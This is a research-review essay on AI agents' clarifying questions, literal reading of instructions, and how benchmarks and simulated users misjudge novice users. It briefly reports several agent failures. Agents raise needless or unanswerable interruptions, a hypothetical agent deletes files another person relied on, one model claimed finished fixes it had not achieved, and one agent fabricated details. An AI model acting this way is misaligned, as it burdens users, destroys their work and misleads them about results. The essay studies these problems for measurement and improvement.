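Models often recognise ambiguity but don't mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most models identified roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked the questions, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

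The gap is probably a little smaller than those figures suggest. Most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. Even so, a model that classifies a question as possibly ambiguous could point that out, but these models nearly always just answered.

When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but were even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages made a question seem answerable. A folder full of price lists might have the same effect on an agent, since it contains plenty of material to work with but doesn't show that the request is incomplete.

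Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful and does little to reward expressing doubt. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model differently. They also studied question answering rather than agents, and the models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Later models varied much more in how often they asked. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three models as agents on office tasks with incomplete instructions and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet.

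An agent that has misunderstood the goal needs the correct information early. In one experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at fixed points and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tasks with a missing goal, the rate was 40% if the agent never learned the goal and 78% if it learned it a tenth of the way through. The rate was 50% if the agent learned the goal 30% of the way through, and by 70% the information no longer helped.

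Information about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs can wait until about halfway through the task. But agents that got the information at that point succeeded only 36% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never got it, so asking that late gained little.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. A higher effort setting may make a model interpret instructions less literally, as Anthropic reports for Opus 4.8, but it could also lead the model to settle more doubts without asking.

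### Rewarding a question for its answer

Research on training models to ask clarifying questions goes back at least to Rao and Daumé's *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018). They collected about 77,000 posts from StackExchange help forums, each paired with a clarifying question and its answer, and built a model to rank such questions on the principle that a good question is one whose expected answer will be useful. Ranking questions doesn't determine whether to ask one, and more recent methods try to teach models both whether to ask and what to ask.

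CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduced in September 2026, rewards these two skills separately. Training works as follows:

1. The model receives a question, some of them ambiguous, and the material needed to answer it. It can ask up to three clarifying questions before answering.
2. GPT-4o plays the user. It knows what the user really wants and replies to each clarifying question.
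3. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, calculates how likely the right answer is with the user's reply and without it. The difference determines the reward for the clarifying question.
4. At the end, the model earns a reward for the accuracy of its answer and a bonus or penalty for its decision to ask or not.
5. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned more than the others likelier.

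The reward in the third step is based on the information gain:

*IG* = log *P*(*y* | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(*y* | conversation without the reply)

Here *y* is the right answer and *P* is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. If a reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and CIGAsk multiplies it by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.33. If the probability stays at 0.2, the reward is zero.

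In one example, a simulated user asked about a company's "operating loss carryforward", a tax item, in a table covering 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and answered correctly.

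In the fourth step, the model gets a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one, and gets nothing for answering a clear question directly. In the main test, which covered financial tables and reports, the model asked about 17% of ambiguous questions without this bonus and 87% with both rewards. With both rewards, its answers scored 0.795 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The same base model trained only on examples never asked and scored 0.581.

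The trained model also asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear questions. About 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. In 100 questions with that mix, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous questions and 22 clear ones, so most of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Someone who always wrote clearly would have to answer a clarifying question about a quarter of the time.

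The decision rule would penalise asking a needless question and failing to ask a necessary one differently, depending on how much each harms the user. CIGAsk penalises them equally. CIGAsk also relies on human judgements of which questions are ambiguous, and Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on those judgements may behave unevenly across groups of users who phrase things differently. They advise developers to adjust the size of the bonus to their own users. That would require data from people who write unusual or incomplete requests, not just from the most active customers.

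### Rewarding questions that people can answer

In April 2026, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig presented CLARITI, a small model that writes clarifying questions for a separate coding agent. They first identified which missing information mattered. Removing details from software problem reports cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, and missing descriptions of the error appeared to hurt performance most.

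They then studied which questions users could plausibly answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or try, and "Which Python version?" was typical. A typical unanswerable question was "What is the optimal version?"

During training, another model checked each set of questions in four stages. It checked whether the report had already answered them, then whether they were generic or repetitive, then whether users could answer them, and finally how much the information was likely to help. A set that failed an early stage earned nothing for the later ones. Otherwise, the final reward was the average of the four scores. Without this order, a model could earn a high score for useless questions that are easy to answer because the answers are already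 in the report.

The coding agent then attempted 250 incomplete reports:

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 percentage points amounts to three tasks. It recovered about three-quarters of the success lost when details were missing.

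Even after training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions counted as answerable, almost the same share as for GPT-5. For each report, a user would get roughly two questions they couldn't answer or had already answered, compared with about three from GPT-5. Much of the improvement for users therefore came from getting fewer questions.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the answerability reward, success fell to 24.4%, little better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its instructions with useless material. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain the large drop in success. The reward probably also changed the questions in some other way.

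Language models played the users in both projects. GPT-4o was given the user's intent in CIGAsk, and GPT-5 was given the complete report in CLARITI, so neither experiment tested whether a real novice would understand a question or know the answer. A simulated florist given the complete request would have the information about the bookkeeper. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the complete report contains.

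A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a reward similar to CIGAsk's for agents that handle shop and airline requests. They point out that if the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any question, the model can be rewarded for vague ones. Their simulated user gave task details only in response to specific, relevant questions. Success rose by 3.7% on average, with 0.3 extra steps. This restriction keeps the model from being rewarded for vague questions, but the results don't show how its questions would work with someone who gives a vague or mistaken answer.

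### Who decides whom the agent asks

OpenAI's newer models ask more often. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra tends to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and warns that it may stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* reports that when the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The florist might then see a plan before any files disappear.

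Both guides give developers prompts to reduce this behaviour. One prompt for GPT-6 instructs the model to finish all the work it is already authorised to do before asking clarifying questions, so that the user has something concrete to review. It also instructs the model not to add warnings or approval steps because of "hypothetical risk". A prompt for GPT-6.2 allows the model to stop only if it is blocked, the scope has changed significantly, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive.

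These settings are sensible for many products. A programmer who has delegated a long task may be annoyed to find that the agent stopped after ten minutes to ask about a file name. But the developer chooses the settings for everyone who uses the product, in effect setting one value of *k*, the cost of asking, for both the florist and the hardware dealer.

The developer also controls whether the agent can ask questions. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a developer who specifies a list of tools has to include the question tool if the agent is to ask questions. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a tool for asking the user questions while work continues, but the tool is not built in. The developer's application has to define it, display the question and return the answer.

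The florist won't see any of this. He could write "ask me if anything is unclear", but he would first need to know that the agent might not ask otherwise, and knowing that is part of prompting skill.

A developer could instead have the agent decide whether to ask based on the request and the action, asking more readily when the target is vague and the next step deletes something. That seems safer than having the agent guess whether the user is a novice or a second-language speaker, since such guesses sometimes led earlier models to serve people worse.

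### Interruptions, unread approvals and questions for experts

Interruptions are more disruptive when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each question delays the other, so how disruptive a question is depends on what else is waiting.

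In one mathematical model, an agent can search existing records for the answer, ask, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and that one search would find it 80% of the time if it is there. The first search then has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the answer probably isn't in the records, and a second search has only about a 13% chance of finding it. At that point, asking may be the better use of time.

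Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. If the agent finds the answer in the meantime, it can withdraw the question. In 864 artificial cases, coordinating the agents' questions reduced total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model accounts for people's limited attention but not their limited knowledge, because it assumes they always answer correctly. Interruptions are probably most disruptive for people who run many agents at once. If those people are also the most experienced, their complaints could lead a developer to remove questions that novices need.

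Users may also approve requests without reading them, though they seem to treat plans more critically than permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, probably partly because most permission prompts concern routine commands. An approval the user hasn't considered gives the agent no new information, so it counts as an unanswered question in the decision rule.

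The third objection is that some questions require expertise the user lacks. When somebody reported unexpected spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked whether they were explicit spaces or "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting software. An ordinary user could not answer that, but could provide the screenshots of correct and incorrect output that CLARITI asked for when given the same fault.

Better wording can't help if the agent doesn't realise that anything is missing. AM-Bench showed this limit. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers to the agents' questions would have recovered a good deal of unfinished work but prevented few violations of unstated constraints.

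### Alternatives to stopping for an answer

When a detail is unclear, an agent can make a reversible assumption, state it and carry on, as OpenAI suggests for GPT-6.2. In the florist's case, the agent would archive the lists and tell him how it had interpreted "old".

Archiving can save more time than asking a question. The novice with a 40% chance of losing 60 minutes loses 24 minutes on average if the agent acts without asking. A question takes 2 minutes and the novice can answer it 60% of the time, so asking reduces the average loss to 11.6 minutes, including the time spent on the question. If archiving reduces the loss from a wrong guess to 10 minutes, the agent can skip the question and the average loss falls to 4 minutes. Asking as well would save another 2.4 minutes on average, barely more than the 2 minutes it takes.

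Archiving doesn't depend on an answer, so it works just as well for a novice who can't give one. But somebody eventually has to notice the problem and know where to look, so the agent should leave a note in the folder for the bookkeeper as well as telling the florist. An agent can't use archiving to undo an email it has sent or a bill it has paid.

An agent that keeps working after it asks a question reduces the delay, but the user still has to make the effort to answer. OpenAI's example is an agent that asks whether a report is for executives or engineers and gathers facts while it waits. The florist's agent could sort the lists by type and date while he finishes with his customer. This works better when the agent is missing a detail than when it is missing the goal, because an agent that has the goal wrong may spend the whole wait on useless work. OpenAI recommends explicitly telling the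 model when nobody has replied and letting it decide how to proceed. If an agent asks for permission to delete files and gets no reply, it should leave them where they are.

Confirmation before an irreversible act is the easiest question to justify, because a wrong guess does the most harm there and such acts should be fairly rare. OpenAI's prompts for GPT-6.2 keep this exception while discouraging other stops. How much the confirmation helps depends on what the user sees. Users are likely to click through "Allow this command?" without thinking, but "Permanently delete 31 files, including 14 wholesale lists, one of them opened last Tuesday?" might remind the florist that the bookkeeper was in the folder that day. For the hardware dealer, the same confirmation would list only retail files, and she could approve it in a few seconds.

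## Testing agents across users with different skill

A test suited to the florist would give agents messages like his and check what happened to the wholesale lists. The best-known tests of coding agents contain few messages like these, partly because their makers removed tasks with incomplete descriptions.

### Whose instructions the tests contain

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, an agent must fix code based on a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether its description was too incomplete to be fair and whether the hidden tests rejected valid solutions, and OpenAI used the harshest rating. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified. OpenAI ruled out 68.3% for incomplete descriptions,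 unfair tests or other faults, and kept 500 of the rest.

The screening made sense as a way to measure programming ability. One of the original tasks had a hidden test that required a warning in exact words, which no agent could have inferred because the project's developers had settled on them in a discussion the agent couldn't see. But the screening may also have removed gaps that a good agent could have filled or asked about, so a high score on the remaining tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would handle the florist's request.

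The screening also missed some faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults, and in 18.8% the hidden tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. OpenAI also found that the training data of every leading model it examined included some of the problems or their solutions. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled release notes that named a setting the hidden tests required but the description left out.

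Memorisation of this kind is especially misleading in a test of incomplete requests, because it looks just like good inference of the user's intent but won't help with a real request from, say, a florist's bookkeeper, whose needs no model has memorised. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced.

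In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang used patterns from developers' real messages to rewrite formal problem reports as short, chat-style requests. Tests of this kind showed a gap between benchmark scores and performance on realistic requests. But Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out in *RealSWE* (2026) that the rewriting changed several things at once, so the tests couldn't show which changes mattered.

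Kim and colleagues studied the content of requests separately from their style. They first examined 718 opening requests from the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected. In 88% of these, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. The developers wrote casually in 87% of requests, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal. Kim and colleagues then made several versions of each of 381 benchmark tasks, with the same correct fix, and ran seven models on them.

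Every model did worse on realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Rewriting a complete description in a casual style made no significant difference. Leaving out what the software should do once fixed lowered the success rate on bug fixes by 8 percentage points. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer, which people often take trouble to supply, brought no measurable benefit on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second in the rankings, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task.

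The seven models did not include the leading ones, and nobody answered the agents' questions. The comparison also doesn't show that benchmarks favour expert prompters, because developers wrote the short requests and the long ones were bug reports written for human maintainers. Benchmarks seem to represent hardly anyone's instructions to an agent, which makes them a poor guide for experts as well as novices.

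### Asking a model to play a novice

Real novices take time to recruit, so researchers often test agents with simulated users. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user plays either an expert, who understands the system and provides complete, precise information, or a non-expert, who is casual and unsure and leaves out details. The task stays the same, so any difference in the agent's results should come from the type of user.

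The table shows the average share of subgoals that each agent reached on 21 airline tasks, such as cancelling a reservation, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-4.1 played the user and judged the results.

| Agent's model | With expert user | With non-expert user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 55% |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 53% |
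| Mistral Nemo | 67% | 36% |

For five of the six models, the gap was at most 8 points. Some other measures didn't show it at all. Given 20 attempts at each task, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 81% of tasks at least once with the expert and 86% with the non-expert, but a real customer doesn't get 20 attempts. The difference in speed was clearer. In its best attempts, the GPT-4.1 agent made a little over half as much progress per turn with the non-expert as with the expert. Experts didn't always do better, because some gave the agent everything in the first message and the agent then made things up.

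The gap shrank when a stronger model played the user. With GPT-5 in that role, the GPT-4.1 agent reached 71% of subgoals for the expert and 73% for the non-expert. Chong and colleagues suggest that a more capable model behaves more like an expert even when told to be a novice.

The instructions to the simulated novice would cause trouble even if the model played the role perfectly. The model is given a full summary of the task and told to leave some of it out, so it can supply the missing details when the agent asks, as can the simulated users in the research on clarifying questions.

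### Why capable models make poor novices

Developers train models to be accurate and helpful, and both traits make it harder for a model to play someone who is poorly informed and unclear. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a study of simulated pupils, calls the result "competence leakage", meaning that the model uses knowledge or reasoning its character shouldn't have.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured one form of leakage in 480 scenes in which a character could not hear or understand something another character said. Each scene had a second version that differed only in the hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used the hidden words 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had heard but still used the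 hidden words.

Five of six commercial models rarely made this mistake, though changing the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points. The reliable fix was to give the model only what its character had observed. For a simulated florist, that means leaving the bookkeeper's needs out of the prompt and using them only to score the result.

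Withholding facts doesn't remove skill, however. A model given no information about the bookkeeper may still write a well-organised request with a date and a folder name. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) simulates pupils by having the model predict what a particular learner would do next, instead of asking it to act as a pupil of a given level. On three sets of exam and exercise data, the spread of simulated scores was 2.4–8.4 times closer to that of real pupils than with the best role-playing method. A similar method might work for instructions, but it would need many messages from real novices.

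### Comparing simulated users with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user with real people in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an online shop or an airline. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how often each task succeeded in five earlier runs with a simulated user, from never to always. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each read four task descriptions and played the customer in each, chatting with an agent built on GPT-4o. Most groups had about 40 people.

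| Group | Success with the agent |
|---|---|
| US, standard American English, all ages | 50.6% |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% |
| US, standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited White speakers of standard English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant.

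Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, success with the simulated user averages 50% across the six levels. That happens to match the result for speakers of standard American English almost exactly, but it is more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on the simulation would therefore overestimate how well its agent served the second group, though its estimate for the first would be about right.

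The match was worse at individual levels of difficulty. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this mismatch is probably chance, since a task that fails five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth attempt whoever the user is. But such chance would affect both dialect groups equally, so it wouldn't explain why the average mismatch was 11.7 points for speakers of standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

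The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated user. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user and 24% to the agent. In the simulation, they attributed 40% to the user and 49% to the agent. Simulated tests could therefore lead a developer to work on the agent's execution and overlook misunderstandings with users. These attributions depend on what one expects of an agent. If a customer gives an incomplete answer and the agent proceeds without checking, both have contributed to the failure.

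*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 τ-bench tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played users, and as high as 77.8% with one of them. The simulated users volunteered more information than people did and stayed more polite. 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences.

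Telling a model to act less helpfully didn't solve the problem. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, Zhou and colleagues asked it to reveal information gradually, hesitate, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but it hesitated too much. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) likewise warns that giving a simulated user a personality can make its behaviour more lifelike but make its successes and failures match real people's less closely.

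Models trained on real users' messages might simulate users better. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants scored substantially lower with such models, which exposed weaknesses that more cooperative simulated users had hidden. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with one such model, UserLM-8B, but they attributed it to the model's difficulty following complex role-play instructions, so a simulated user that makes tasks harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

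For *AppWorld-UL* (2026), researchers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be incorrect, so the simulated user passed on its information accurately, which real novices often fail to do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated customers in tests like τ-bench also differ from real users because they have a fixed goal they can't abandon. Such tests can't reproduce the users in chat records who leave without getting what they needed.

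Checks on simulated users also miss some faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately altered a simulated user so that it gave one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of checks detected it. A simulated user that writes complete messages could similarly, if unintentionally, favour the literal agent in a comparison of literal and inferring agents.

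### A test with real instructions

To find out who pays for literal reading, researchers would need instructions from real people for tasks whose correct results they already know. They could run such a test as follows:

1. Fix the intended outcome of each task before anyone writes an instruction. For the shops, every retail list dated before 2026 should be gone and every wholesale list should still be there. If several outcomes would do, record them all.
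2. Recruit groups that differ in prompting skill, domain knowledge and first language, and randomly give some members of each group two minutes to write and others ten. Measure prompting skill with a separate exercise, so that success on the main tasks doesn't determine who counts as skilled.
3. Explain the tasks without supplying the words. Participants could see a folder before and after the clean-up, or hear the background in their first language. Some should learn that a bookkeeper uses the wholesale lists and others should not, as in a real shop.
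4. Run every agent on every instruction, several times, with the same harness, permissions and effort setting. Also run it on a complete reference instruction for each task, much as AM-Bench pairs full requests with incomplete ones.
5. In a smaller set of live sessions, assign people to agents at random. Have them answer the agent's questions themselves, look at the result, and say whether they accept it.

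The fourth step gives each agent the same recorded first messages, which makes the comparison fair. The live sessions are necessary because the conversations diverge as soon as one agent asks a question and another doesn't. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division. They suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then checking that the ranking of the agents holds.

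A test of the hypothesis itself should include at least two agents that differ only in how literally they interpret instructions. A company that trains models could make such a pair. Outsiders could approximate it by giving one model two system prompts, one telling it to infer the most useful action and the other telling it to do only what the instructions state. This would test the effect of prompting a model to be more or less literal, though perhaps not the full effect of training.

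### What to report

The first result to publish is each group's success rate, with the worst group's rate beside the average. In a hypothetical product where experts send 80% of requests and novices send 20%, replacing the agent could raise the average success rate even if the novices' rate fell.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' success | 80% | 88% |
| Novices' success | 60% | 50% |
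| Average over all requests | 76% | 80.4% |
| Worst group's success | 60% | 50% |

The average rises by 4.4 points while novices lose 10. A company that looked only at the average would call this an improvement.

Comparing a group's success rate with the rate on reference instructions for the same tasks helps to explain the group's result. If the new agent succeeds on 90% of reference instructions and 50% of novices' instructions, the novices' loss is 40 points, which comes from the instructions because the tasks are the same. If success on the reference instructions had also fallen, the agent would have become worse at the tasks themselves. The hypothesis predicts that novices' loss will exceed experts' loss by more with the literal agent than with the inferring one.

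A run should count as a success if the agent produced the intended outcome without damaging anything else, as in the scoring by Ji and colleagues. An agent's signal that it has finished is very weak evidence of success. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which used 50 programming tasks, one model submitted a fix in 99% of its runs but solved the problem in 18%.

The live sessions would show the share of runs in which the user accepted a wrong result. This measures unnoticed failure more directly than studies of chat logs, which infer it from a user's silence.

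The researchers should also count the agent's questions and how many of them the user could answer, and measure the time users spend writing instructions, answering questions, and checking and repairing the agent's work. A group could match the experts' success rate by spending three times as long, and the success rate alone would not show the extra time. The researchers should record lost files and harm to other people separately, because converting them into minutes would require assigning a value to each file.

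### How many runs it takes

Small differences require a lot of runs. To distinguish success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 70% and 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 runs per group. For 70% and 60%, it gives about 350.

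Forty people doing four tasks each produce 160 runs. With 160 runs per group and success rates near 50%, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 16 percentage points. *Lost in Simulation* found no significant difference between countries, but with groups of this size, that is weak evidence that the agent served them equally well.

Running one person's message 1,370 times wouldn't satisfy the formula, because the result would describe that message rather than the group. Several messages from the same person also tend to succeed or fail together. If each person writes ten instructions and the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many runs, or about 2,600 per group from some 260 people. The tasks should vary too, or the result may hold only for price lists.

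The hypothesis needs still more data because it is about a difference between two gaps. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap between novices and experts takes roughly twice as many runs per group for each agent as detecting a 5-point gap for a single agent. Giving both agents the same instructions reduces the number of runs needed, since an instruction that is hard for one agent is often hard for the other.

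The worst group's result may also be low by chance. If eight groups all have a true success rate of 70% and each provides 100 runs, the lowest observed rate will average about 63 or 64%. Researchers should repeat the test on the group that did worst before concluding that the agent serves it badly.

### What people meant, who they are and how they change

A test that fixes the outcome in advance also fixes the participant's goal, but real users bring their own goals and sometimes work them out only when they see a result. Automatic scoring can miss what they cared about. Zhou and colleagues compared τ-bench's scores with people's judgments. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of the disagreement comes from tasks in which the agent correctly refused a request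 that broke the shop's rules.

The user's opinion can't replace the automatic score either, because the florist would approve the deletion. For real tasks, researchers could interview the user after the message is written but before the agent starts, when questions can no longer influence the wording. They could ask which files must survive and who else uses them, then ask the bookkeeper the same questions. These interviews are slow, so they would suit a few dozen cases used to check the larger test.

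Grouping users raises a privacy problem. Researchers need to know people's first language, experience and perhaps age, and together these details can identify someone in a small group. Seshadri and colleagues found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. Volunteers can consent to give this information, and researchers can withhold results for very small groups. If a company instead had a model guess its customers' backgrounds from their writing, the guesses would often be wrong.

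A company could avoid using personal data by grouping messages according to what they omit, such as a folder name or limits. This analysis could run on ordinary traffic and would show which omissions cause harm. It wouldn't show who omits these details, or whether the same people also miss the resulting errors.

Users also change how they write instructions. Someone who has used a literal agent for a month may have learned to list exceptions, so a test built on first-day messages would overstate their later losses. The reverse can happen when a company replaces a model, because people keep writing for the old one. In the image-copying experiment by Jahani and colleagues, replaying old prompts captured only about half the benefit of the better model.

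To measure how well users adapt to an agent, researchers could follow the same people for several weeks, give them new tasks each time, and switch a random half to another agent partway through. Novices might catch up quickly, but people learn from the errors they notice, so those who miss the most errors may adapt the least. Some people will also stop using the agent. If novices quit after losing a file, those who remain will appear more successful every week, so researchers need to contact the people who left and count their losses too.
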